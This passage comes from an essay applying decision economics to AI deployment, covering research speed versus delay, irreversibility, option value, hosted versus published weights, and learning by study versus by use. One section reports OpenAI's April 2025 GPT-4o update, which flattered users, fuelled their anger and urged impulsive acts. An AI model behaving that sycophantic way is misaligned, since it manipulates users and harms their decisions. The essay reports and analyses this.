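At the other extreme, research at a speed of 0.2 a year has about a 0.4% chance of producing an answer if only a week remains before the commitment. Making it ten times faster raises the chance to only about 4%, so when T is close to zero, extra funding helps very little unless people also delay. Delay, in turn, helps little when r is close to zero, unless people also fund research. If r is 0.002 a year, extending the time from one year to ten raises the chance of an answer from 0.2% to 2%.

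Each side of the dispute therefore has a reason to want part of what the other proposes. People who want to fund research while deployment continues need enough time before deployment becomes irreversible, and people who want to delay deployment in order to learn need research to be productive. The formula does not show that delay is worthwhile. Each period out of use loses an expected 2.5, so delay is worthwhile only if research exceeds a minimum speed.

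### Money and time in a model of AI development

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not Joshua Gans), found a similar dependence in a model of a leading AI company. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) considers the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. In the model, going through this period at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from an example by the AI Futures Project and does not offer them as estimates.

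Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. A month's pause lets safety research reduce the hazard still ahead, but existing systems stay in use for another month and add some of their own. At the start of the period, safety research removes about 8.6% of the remaining hazard a month, before a small adjustment for compounding, and the value of a month is

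0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117.

A one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. If the company also moves the computing power it would have used to build stronger models into safety research, the chance falls to about 68%. If it instead gives customers that computing power, along with the share it usually reserves for safety, safety research slows by half and the chance falls only to about 74%. If the pause yields no safety learning, it slightly increases the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise finds that when safety research produces nothing, a month of delay only adds exposure.

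The source of the computing power matters too. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from the development of stronger models. Both speed up safety research, but only the second also delays new capabilities, which gives safety research more time. Taking computing power from development therefore raises both r and T in the simple formula, but people are also exposed to each generation of systems for longer and wait longer for better ones.

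### What the simple formula leaves out

Doubling a research budget may not double research speed. Nobody has measured the true relationship, but Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest grows with the square root of the share of computing power it receives. Under this assumption, doubling the usual share increases learning by about a fifth, and 20 times the usual share produces only 2.74 times the learning. If r behaved the same way, doubling the share would raise q from 18% to 21%, while doubling the time would raise it to 33%.

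Research speed may also change over time. A new field may spend years developing its methods and then progress quickly, or it may answer the easy questions first and then slow down. Deployment can also affect research speed. *Characterising uncertainty in the assessment of medical devices* (Rothery, Claxton and colleagues, 2017) points out that early approval of a device can prevent the research that would show whether it works. Patients may not join a trial when they can get the device anyway, and the manufacturer has less reason to pay for one.

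The formula assumes a single question about harm, with an answer that stays useful. Decisions about AI involve many questions, and the values of answering them can't simply be added together. In Howard's bidding example, learning both unknowns is worth slightly more than the sum of the values of learning each alone. Answers also become obsolete. Rothery and colleagues note that evidence about a treatment loses its value when a better treatment replaces it, and a finding about one AI model may lose its value when the company releases the next.

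Finally, the formula assumes that decision-makers act on the answer. If the chance that they will is only 50%, research that was worth 1.1 is worth about 0.54. Rothery and colleagues describe a "dragging effect" in health care, where technologies are often hard to withdraw once they are in use. A government that funds research while deployment continues may get its answer on time but be unable to respond because too many people already depend on the technology.

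## Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

People's dependence on a technology is one of several reasons its deployment can be hard to undo, and these reasons affect the case for waiting differently.

Harm is irreversible when it outlasts the technology that caused it. When governments banned Midgley's lead additive, they prevented further poisoning but could not cure the people already poisoned. Adoption is irreversible when people cannot easily stop using the technology. A hospital that dismissed its radiologists after buying an AI system to read scans would have to keep using the system for some time, even if it discovered a serious fault. Publishing knowledge is an irreversible release because no one can take the knowledge back. If a laboratory publishes instructions for making a virus more infectious, a government can close the laboratory, but other people will still have the instructions.

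### Hosted models and published weights

A company that hosts an AI model keeps the weights on its own computers, so if the model turns out to be harmful, the company can change it or switch it off for everybody. A company that publishes the weights lets anyone download the model and run it independently. Nobody can then recall those copies, and the company can't repair a fault in them. It can only offer a corrected version, and anyone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old one.

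A hosted model is easier to withdraw than published weights, but for some harms this difference matters less. Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo what people have already done with it, and thieves might copy the weights before the company withdraws it. Published weights matter less as better models replace them, although a dangerous method that the model can explain remains dangerous. Publication also protects people from losing a model they rely on, and some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o would have welcomed that protection.

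### Withdrawing GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a hosted model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tests before the release had generally looked good, and the company recognised the problem only once the update was in use. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

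This deployment was unusually easy to undo because OpenAI still had the old version and nobody had had time to build their work around the new one. But restoring the old version did not reverse any rash decisions people had already made with the new model's encouragement.

Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and took the older model out of ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days Altman announced that paying users could keep it.

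OpenAI (2026) said in January that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model, and that it would now retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), but they still protested. Fortune (2026) reports that when Altman appeared on a live podcast that month, the hosts received thousands of messages about the model. Some business customers kept it until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026), about eight months after OpenAI first tried to remove it.

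OpenAI could have switched GPT-4o off at any time, but doing so would have upset its customers. In August it was replacing the model with a newer product, and it might have been firmer about the withdrawal if it had found GPT-4o to be dangerous. But The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, so the quality that worried OpenAI in April may also have been part of what users didn't want to lose. A technology is harder to withdraw when users are attached to the quality that makes it harmful.

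Reversibility therefore comes in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about forests. A forest that grows back on land farmers have cleared may look much like the old one, but its ecology will be different.

### Developing a wilderness

Economists first worked out the value of avoiding an irreversible step by studying land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by Claude Henry showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can make people too willing to develop a natural area.

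Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the argument using a planner who decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop now and how much later. Development is permanent. The planner knows the present benefits but not the future ones, because a species on the land might turn out to be valuable. Benefits rise in proportion to the area, so the best choice is to develop all of it or none.

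Developing all the land now is worth the same whether or not the planner will find out the species' value before the later decision, because no land will be left to decide about. Leaving the land alone is worth more if the planner will find out, because the planner can then develop the land if the species is worthless and preserve it if the species is valuable. The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of waiting relative to developing now. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy in such cases will generally involve "some restriction of the activity".

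Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn found in a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico. It grows back every year without replanting, so breeders might use it to produce cheaper corn. They assume a 25% chance that preserving its habitat brings any such benefit. The chance to find out whether it does before deciding is worth $328 million, even though the expected future benefits are $3.1 billion from development and under $0.8 billion from preservation. The planner should develop now only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million.

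### Two parts of the value of waiting

The economist Christian Traeger divides the value of waiting into two parts. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that people should take an irreversible step now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

The net present value is the expected total value of taking the step now, compared with never taking it. The quasi-option value is what people gain from learning if they postpone the step. The simple option value is what they could gain by taking the step later even if they learned nothing in the meantime.

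In the running example, suppose that nobody can undo deployment, and that everyone finds out between the two periods whether the technology is harmful, even if it is not in use. This is independent learning. At a 15% chance of harm, the terms are as follows.

- Deploying now is worth 2.5 in each period, so the net present value is 5.
- If people wait and learn nothing, they deploy in the second period and gain an expected 2.5. This is the simple option value.
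- If they wait and learn the truth, they deploy only a harmless technology and gain an expected 8.5. The extra 6 from learning is the quasi-option value.

The net present value of 5 is less than 6 + 2.5 = 8.5, so people should wait, even though deploying now has a positive expected value.

At 10%, however, people should deploy now. Each period of use is then worth 5, so the net present value is 10. This exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value (4) and the simple option value (5), which is 9.

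| Chance of harm | Net present value | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 2 | 7.5 | 9.5 | Deploy |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 5 | 9 | Deploy |
| 12% | 8 | 4.8 | 4 | 8.8 | Wait |
| 15% | 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 8.5 | Wait |
| 20% | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Wait |
| 25% | −5 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | Wait |

If p is the chance of harm, deploying now is worth 2(10 − 50p) and waiting is worth 10(1 − p). They are equal when

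20 − 100p = 10 − 10p, which gives p = 1/9, or about 11%.

If people expected to learn nothing more, they would deploy whenever the chance of harm was below 20%. Irreversibility and learning together therefore change the decision only when the chance of harm is between about 11% and 20%. Below that range the technology is safe enough to deploy now, and above it people would hold back even with nothing more to learn.

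The row for 12% shows why the simple option value matters. Someone who compared only the net present value of 8 with the quasi-option value of 4.8 would deploy now, overlooking that people who wait can still deploy later and so lose only the first period's benefits.

The comparison is simpler when a period of use has a positive expected value. By waiting at 15%, people give up 2.5 in the first period and avoid an expected loss of 6 in the second. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes this loss as a kind of tax on acting early.

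In this example, the net gain from waiting is 8.5 − 5 = 3.5, which is less than the quasi-option value of 6. The most that people should pay now for the promise of an answer between the periods is also 3.5, since without that promise they would deploy at once and get 5. Fisher and Hanemann show that the quasi-option value can exceed the ordinary value of information in this way, because it assumes that people have postponed the step. A perfect answer before the first period would be worth 12, twice the quasi-option value.

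Impatience can reverse the result. Traeger describes a project that costs 1 and then pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Starting it now is worth 1 on average. An investor who waits a period can avoid paying for a failure, but also receives the payoff from a success later. Waiting is better only if a payoff one period later counts for more than two thirds as much as the same payoff today. In the running example at 15%, people should wait if second-period results count for more than about 42% as much as first-period ones.

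### If people can undo deployment

Now suppose people can withdraw the technology at no cost once they learn that it is harmful. With a 15% chance of harm, deploying now has an expected value of 2.5 in the first period. In the second period people keep the technology only if it is harmless, which adds an expected 8.5. The total is 11, compared with 8.5 for waiting, because people learn the same thing at the same time either way and waiting only loses them a period of use.

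Being able to withdraw the technology thus raises the value of deploying it immediately from 5 to 11. If publishing an AI model's weights made its deployment irreversible while hosting the model kept it fully reversible, publishing would need to bring more than 6 in extra benefits to be the better choice.

Withdrawing a technology usually causes some loss, as it did with GPT-4o. If the loss from withdrawing a harmful technology is c, immediate deployment at a 15% chance of harm is worth 11 − 0.15c, which is more than 8.5 as long as c is below about 17. If c is 40, withdrawing is no better than leaving the technology in use, and the value of immediate deployment falls back to 5. Immediate deployment can therefore be better than waiting even when withdrawal would be quite difficult, and someone who calls a deployment irreversible ought to estimate the loss from withdrawing it.

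Partial withdrawal gives a similar result. Suppose a company can switch off its own service but some copies stay in use, and benefits and damage are both proportional to the remaining use. Deploying now is then better at 15% if less than about 42% of the use continues. This would not hold if a few criminals could do most of the damage with the model.

Withdrawing a technology does not help if the harm itself is irreversible. If one period of use caused damage of 50 in the second period as well, whether or not people stopped using the technology, withdrawal would save nothing and deploying now would again be worth 5. A company that says it can switch off its model has addressed only the concern that adoption can't be reversed. It also needs to show that switching the model off would stop the damage.

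### Uncertainty that nobody will resolve

In this model, knowing less about a technology is more reason to wait only if waiting resolves some of the uncertainty. As the OECD's chapter puts it, if ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". If people learn nothing between the periods, the quasi-option value is zero. Waiting at 15% is then worth 2.5, and deploying irreversibly is worth 5.

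Suppose again that experts consider two rates of harm equally likely, and that the two average 15%. Experts may learn from research during the first period which rate is right, but they will not learn whether this particular technology is harmful. The table shows what waiting is worth for three pairs of rates, and for the original case in which people do learn whether the technology is harmful.

| What people may learn | Waiting without learning | Waiting with learning | Quasi-option value |
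|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is 10% or 20% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The rate is 5% or 25% | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| The rate is 0% or 30% | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| The technology is harmless or harmful | 2.5 | 8.5 | 6 |

Learning which of the two rates is right becomes more valuable the further apart they are, but it may not justify waiting. With rates of 5% and 25%, waiting is worth 3.75, still less than the 5 from deploying now.

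When the rates are 10% and 20%, learning has no value because, in Graham-Tomasi's terms, nothing people learned could show that their first decision was wrong.

The model also assumes that people learn equally well with or without the technology. Fisher and Hanemann make this assumption because a botanist can study a wild plant without building on its habitat. The assumption is less plausible for faults like the one OpenAI recognised through use of its GPT-4o update.

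There is little evidence about how large the quasi-option value usually is. The OECD's chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about how to value a forest. In another study, researchers asked 158 people what they would pay to improve water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. They valued the chance to learn more for another year at over 75% of their average willingness to pay.

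### When the prospect of learning does not favour restraint

Expecting to know more later justifies more caution now for some choices but not all, although Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result is sometimes taken as a general rule. Epstein (1980) showed this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. He confirmed the result for all-or-nothing choices. If waiting is best when people expect poor information, it is still best when they expect better information. The same holds for a planner who decides how much farmland to pave over for highways. But when an early choice also affects how well off people will be later, expecting better information can justify less caution.

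In one of Epstein's examples, a person divides their wealth between three periods and will learn more about investment returns before the second. Although spending money is irreversible, the prospect of this news could lead them to save either more or less now. They have a reason to save more, because they will be able to invest the money better. But better investment will also make them richer, which is a reason to spend more now.

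Which reason is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they become richer. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption brings the same gain. The prospect of learning makes the person save more if the value is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

In Epstein's other exception, a firm must order machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers after learning more. The prospect of learning leads the firm to order fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, but it may order more if workers cannot, so that it can take advantage of a high price.

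Many economists had argued that governments should cut emissions more now because they would understand the damage better later. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions for predicting whether the prospect of learning calls for larger or smaller cuts now. In a working-paper version, they added learning to an existing empirical model and found that, for most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information meant governments should cut emissions less now.

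This can happen because cutting emissions is also costly, and governments that wait may learn they need to cut less. If they learn they need to cut more, they can make deeper cuts later. Early emissions would constrain them only if they later wanted to emit less than zero, which Gollier, Jullien and Treich consider rather unlikely in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000).

Gollier and colleagues worked out when the prospect of learning more should make people more careful with a substance that may be toxic. In their model, people choose how much to consume in each of two periods, and the damage depends on the total that has built up. Before the second period, scientists learn more about how toxic the substance is.

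The prospect of learning more has two opposite effects on consumption in the first period. People expect to make better choices later, so they can worry less about the future and consume more now. But their later consumption will vary more, since they will cut back after bad news and consume freely after good news. People may prepare for this added risk by consuming less now.

The balance depends on the function v(x), which gives the value of consuming an amount x. Risk aversion, A, measures how strongly people dislike risk. Prudence, P, measures how much more they set aside when the future becomes riskier. In terms of the first three derivatives of v,

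A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces early consumption only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion (P ≥ 2A). This condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if it has only two possible outcomes, or if the utility function v belongs to a family that economists often use.

One member of that family has constant relative risk aversion, γ. For this function, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, so the condition becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1, the same threshold as in Epstein's savings example. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not show whether people's γ is above or below 1.

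Their simulations show how much γ can matter. The substance is equally likely to be more or less toxic, and the news can move the probability of each from 50% to 30% or 70%. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of this news reduces early consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if people also cannot remove what they have already added to the stock. With γ at 1, the prospect of news has no effect unless the stock is irreversible in this way. With γ at 2, it raises early consumption when people can reduce the stock freely, and can raise or lower it when they cannot.

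Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to keep more flexibility when there is more uncertainty has "a weak economic basis", because of these other effects. But Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary, so the irreversibility effect may still hold when people don't meet it. They accept that the effect fails in two cases, but consider these somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice.

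*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods, which means a high γ in the standard function above. Some estimates of γ are very high, so the exceptions may be less rare than Narain and colleagues suggest.

The exceptions apply to some decisions about AI more than others. Publishing a model's weights is nearly an all-or-nothing choice. If people will learn about the model's harms whether or not its weights are published, Epstein's result means that the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting. However, a government that decides how quickly companies may expand their use of hosted models is choosing an amount. If harm builds up with total use and the government can offset early use by cutting back later, the prospect of better information could justify more use now.

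## Whether harms can be found by study or only through use

In the irreversible example, waiting was worth 8.5 because people could learn, without deploying the technology, whether it was harmful. If they could find out only by using it, they would learn nothing by waiting and would do better to deploy at once. The case for waiting therefore depends on how people learn about the harm, which economists have argued about since the 1980s.

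### The argument about exploratory drilling

Arrow and Fisher assumed in 1974 that people learn about a wilderness while it is left undeveloped. Two 1984 papers, Freeman's *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* and Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, separately considered the case where people can learn the consequences of development only by developing. In that case, leaving all the land alone keeps the choice open but doesn't help anyone make it, so it is better to develop at least a little now and see what happens.

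Fisher and Hanemann accepted this point in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, a 1985 working paper, and said it hardly needed algebra. They rejected Freeman's other claim, that quasi-option value can be negative even when people learn without developing. They thought he had confused quasi-option value with the net gain from waiting. In the running example with a 10% chance of harm, the quasi-option value is 4, but waiting is worth 1 less than deploying.

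Their main reply was that the argument depends on two factual questions, whether development is the only way to get the information and how much development that takes. A company that wants to know whether there is enough oil under the sea off California has to drill exploratory wells, which are already a form of development. But the wells provide information about the benefits of development. In most conservation decisions, the larger uncertainty is about environmental damage or the value of leaving the land alone. Biologists can study both without developing the land, for example by testing plants for medicinal properties, though a plan to build there may prompt somebody to pay for the study.

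This reply works less well for some effects of AI. A plant has its medicinal properties whether or not anyone builds a road nearby, but AI tutors cannot affect how hard pupils work until pupils have them.

### How much use an answer requires

Freeman assumed that people learn nothing without development and everything from any amount of it, however small. On that assumption learning by use is almost as good as study. Suppose that deploying the technology irreversibly to 1% of its full scale would reveal whether it is harmful. Over two periods this is worth

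0.01 × 2.5 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 0.01 × (−40) = 8.465.

The terms are the value of the pilot in the first period, the value of full deployment in the second period if the technology is harmless, and the continuing loss if it is harmful and people cannot withdraw the pilot. The total is only slightly less than the 8.5 from waiting for a study.

A pilot that must reach a share k of full deployment before it reveals anything is worth 8.5 − 3.5k, which is 7.8 if k is one fifth and 6.75 if k is one half. If the harm shows up only at full scale, the pilot is worth 5, the same as deploying without learning anything.

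Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give a formula that covers many of the cases in between. A trial release to m users has a chance (m/κ)ᵅ of producing information, where κ is the number of users that makes information certain and α is below 1, so the earliest users add the most to that chance. If κ is a million and α is one half, 10,000 users give a 10% chance of information and 250,000 give a 50% chance. When α is close to zero, a tiny trial is enough, as in Freeman's case. When κ is the whole population, only a full release is certain to produce information.

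In this model, even a successful trial leaves some doubt, because short-run effects may differ from lasting ones.

Companies have begun to run trials of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as a way to learn about risks before wider deployment. They recall that when they first presented their work, many people doubted that a firm would hold back a product for that reason.

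A business that buys AI faces a smaller version of the same choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI, run a limited pilot or wait. A pilot earns less at first, but the firm learns how to use AI in its own work without committing to a system that may soon be obsolete. Rapid progress can therefore justify more experiments without justifying an irreversible commitment.

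### Learning that comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies Arrow and Fisher's assumption to AI. In its model, society learns about the risks over time, at a rate that does not depend on how widely it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification, but a reasonable one, because people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption.

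The model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability μ of bringing a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ. It then damages every sector using the technology in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. Each of those sectors also has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

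A year without a disaster is mild evidence that there will never be one, so μ falls over time:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability (μ) that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, they assume it arrives at a rate (λ) of 5% a year, which means an average wait of 20 years. If nothing has happened after 20 years, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

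To see when a sector should switch, let M be the quality of the old technology and N the quality of the new one, with growth rates m and n. Let ρ be the discount rate. Suppose that each unit of quality produces one unit of output, and that after a disaster the new technology also does δ units of damage for each unit of its quality. Before any disaster, society should switch the sector when

N − M > μλη [M/(ρ − m) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − n)].

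The left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The bracket is what a trapped sector loses. It forgoes the output it would have produced with the old technology, and it suffers damage that exceeds the new technology's output. Both losses continue indefinitely, so the formula sums their discounted value over all future years.

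The condition becomes easier to meet as μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows. Sectors with little potential for damage should switch early, and the most dangerous ones should switch last.

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4% and the old technology's growth at 2%. They assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

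The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and the two economists stress how uncertain the inputs are. The results depend heavily on the rate λ. If a disaster would take 5 years to arrive on average rather than 20, the adoption condition gives about 21 and 25 years instead. But λ measures both how soon the danger arrives and how soon people can stop worrying about it, so a higher λ does not simply represent better research.

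### Why faster improvement can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector that cannot stop using a fast-improving technology suffers more. Faster improvement also puts most of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of the total.

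Both reasons affect the condition through the term ρ − n. A net loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6%, discounted at 4%, adds up to 1/0.014, or about 71. If the loss grows at 3.8%, the total is 500. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

The result has limits. For some time after the technology appears, faster growth may speed up adoption, because the new technology soon gains a larger lead over the old one. The result also holds only where the damage is larger than what the technology produces. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for more adoption.

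The technology in this model improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. This assumption is doubtful for AI, since companies fund development partly with revenue from customers and find faults by watching how customers use their products. If slow adoption also slowed improvement, delay would have a larger downside than it does in the model.

### Why firms adopt too fast

Private firms face the same adoption condition, except that they count only the damage that falls on them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a firm bears the square root of the total damage, so if society would suffer damage of four times output, the firm counts only two times output. On their figures, firms would then complete adoption in roughly 30 years instead of just over 40, or in roughly 40 instead of almost 60.

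Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. A social media platform could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even if the result was disastrous for democracy. It would then adopt AI early, though its sector should be among the last to do so.

Firms that ignore damage to other people would adopt a technology too fast even if everybody knew the exact chance of a disaster. This is a separate argument for slowing deployment, and it does not depend on anyone learning anything.

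### Learning that comes from use

Gans changed the assumption about how people learn whether a technology is harmful, and got different advice. His model focuses mainly on learning by use, as opposed to learning that needs no adoption, which he calls "lab learning". In the first of the model's two periods, people choose what share of full deployment to allow, and that share equals the chance that they discover the harm if the technology is harmful. For example, a 30% deployment has a 30% chance of exposing a harmful technology. The model assumes that a safe technology is never mistaken for a harmful one.

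Take the running example at a 15% chance of harm, and suppose first that people can withdraw the technology freely. The first period is worth 2.5x. In the second they deploy fully unless they have discovered harm, which is worth 8.5 from the harmless case minus 6(1 − x) for harm they have missed. The total is

2.5x + 8.5 − 6(1 − x) = 2.5 + 8.5x.

This rises with x, so people should deploy fully at once and get 11. They would also get 11 by deploying at once if study could give them the answer. If they hold back, they get 8.5 with study but only 2.5 with learning by use.

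The prospect of learning can even justify deploying a technology that loses money on average. At a 25% chance of harm, the first period of full use loses 2.5, but what people learn makes the second period worth 7.5, for a total of 5. For a chance of harm p, full deployment is worth 20 − 60p, so it breaks even at one third, compared with 20% without learning.

Full deployment is the best way to learn here only because the chance of detecting harm rises in proportion to use. If a pilot at one fifth of full use were enough to show for certain whether the technology is harmful, the pilot would be worth 7 when the chance of harm is 25%, compared with 5 for full deployment.

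Now suppose that people cannot withdraw the technology. They may discover that it is harmful and still be stuck with the share x already in use. The chance of this is 0.15x and the loss is 40x, so it takes 6x² off the total:

2.5 + 8.5x − 6x².

The slope of this expression, 8.5 − 12x, is zero when x is about 0.71, so the best first step is to deploy to about 71% of full scale. This is worth 5.5, only half a unit more than deploying everything at once and much less than the 8.5 from waiting for a study. Learning by use helps little if people cannot act on most of what they learn.

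For other values of p, the best first step is full deployment if the chance of harm is up to about 11%. Between 11% and 23%, it is a partial deployment of (1 − p)/(8p). Above 23%, people would not learn enough from any first step to make up for its expected damage. These thresholds come from maximising the objective function in Gans's January 2024 draft. The draft's own solution formulas do not follow from that function, and would put the best first step at 92% instead of 71% and the limit for reversible deployment at 50% instead of one third.

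Gans presents his results in a table comparing adoption with and without each way of learning. The table below does the same for the running example. Each cell gives the best deployment in the first period, with its value over both periods in brackets. The "study" column assumes that study will provide a conclusive answer by the second period.

| Case | No learning | Study | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
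| Reversible, 15% chance of harm | Full (5) | Full (11) | Full (11) |
| Reversible, 22% | None (0) | None (7.8) | Full (6.8) |
| Irreversible, 15% | Full (5) | None (8.5) | 71% (5.5) |
| Irreversible, 22% | None (0) | None (7.8) | 44% (0.7) |

Compared with no learning, the prospect of a study never increases deployment in the first period. The prospect of learning through use can increase or reduce it. When deployment is irreversible, an optimist who expects to learn through use deploys a little less, while a pessimist who would otherwise have refused the technology tries it on some scale.

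Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly because of how he thinks people will find out about the harms. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge in their conclusion that early adoption might help society learn about misuse, and might justify trying the technology in a few sectors, but they leave this for later work.

Economic Policy's summary puts Gans's finding more strongly, saying that the precautionary argument is "turned on its head" when only real-world use reveals the harms. This is right for reversible deployment, but in the irreversible case at 15%, the best policy still holds back 29% of the deployment. The summary also says that Gans's argument weakens when people cannot undo a rollout.

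People may also learn from use too late to switch to something better. Gans notes that developers tend to concentrate on a few designs, and that by the time a design's harms emerge, it may be so far ahead that nobody can easily replace it. He would fund research on alternative designs in advance. He also points out that preparations to limit the damage, such as better defences against cyberattacks, make learning from use less valuable because there is less harm left to avoid.

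### When study and use both teach

Most decisions involve both kinds of learning. Attanasi and Montesano (2011), in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, added learning by development to a model in which people may also learn without it. They found that this can lead people to preserve more land, the opposite of what Freeman's argument suggests. Someone who would have developed everything at once now has a reason to develop part of the land and wait for the result.

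The same is true of the irreversible example at 15%. Suppose that research during the first period has some chance of showing that a harmful technology is harmful, and that use has a separate chance equal to x, as in Gans's model.

| Chance that study exposes harm | Best first step with study alone | Best first step with study and use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Full (5) | 71% (5.5) |
| 30% | Full (5) | 58% (5.7) |
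| 50% | None (5.5) | 42% (6.0) |
| 100% | None (8.5) | None (8.5) |

If study has a 30% chance of giving an answer, people who ignore learning by use would deploy everything, while people who take it into account would hold back 42%. Without study, the second group would hold back only 29%. Attanasi and Montesano likewise found that the extra preservation grows as learning without development becomes more likely. In the 50% row, study alone would justify waiting, but the chance to learn by use leads to some deployment.

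Supporters of learning by use have a reason to fund laboratory research too, because better research allows the irreversible first step to be smaller.

### Which AI harms testing can find

According to Gans, studying a technology before release works when the process being studied behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world. Regulators already rely on such studies for medicines, building methods and many physical products, and he thinks they could work for AI in those fields too. They work less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour in response to the technology, because researchers can measure the direct effect on a few users but not what happens after everyone has adjusted.

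Dangerous capabilities can mostly be found by study. To find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack or help design a biological weapon, experts can ask it to try in a controlled setting. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this practice, known as red-teaming, as a way to identify risks before deployment. If the model succeeds, the testers know that it has the ability without having to release it. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because somebody else may find a way of asking that the testers missed. Testers also learn much less about how many people will try to misuse the model once they have it.

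The effects of AI on schools are harder to study in advance. Gans suggests that AI may make pupils' work difficult to assess, which could discourage them from doing any, but that over a longer period it may also give them new and more personal ways to learn. An early study might find only the first effect and so delay a useful technology. Conversely, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and change people's behaviour only after millions were using it.

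Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as their example of irreversibility. They write that once secondary schools have adopted language models, it may be impossible to reverse this even after it becomes clear that pupils learn less. If Gans is right about how people would discover the harm, and Acemoglu and Lensman are right about what could be done afterwards, schooling belongs in the most worrying part of the table, where people can discover harms only through use and cannot fully act on what they find.

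Some of AI's effects on work have already been found through use. *Learning by Doing* (2025), an article from the American policy institute AEI, reports a study by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson of people starting their careers in jobs exposed to AI. Since 2022, employment growth among them had fallen 13% behind that of their peers in less exposed jobs, while employment among experienced workers in the exposed jobs had held steady or grown. Nobody could have measured this in a laboratory, but by the time the figures were available, these young people had already spent up to three years looking for work in a changed market.

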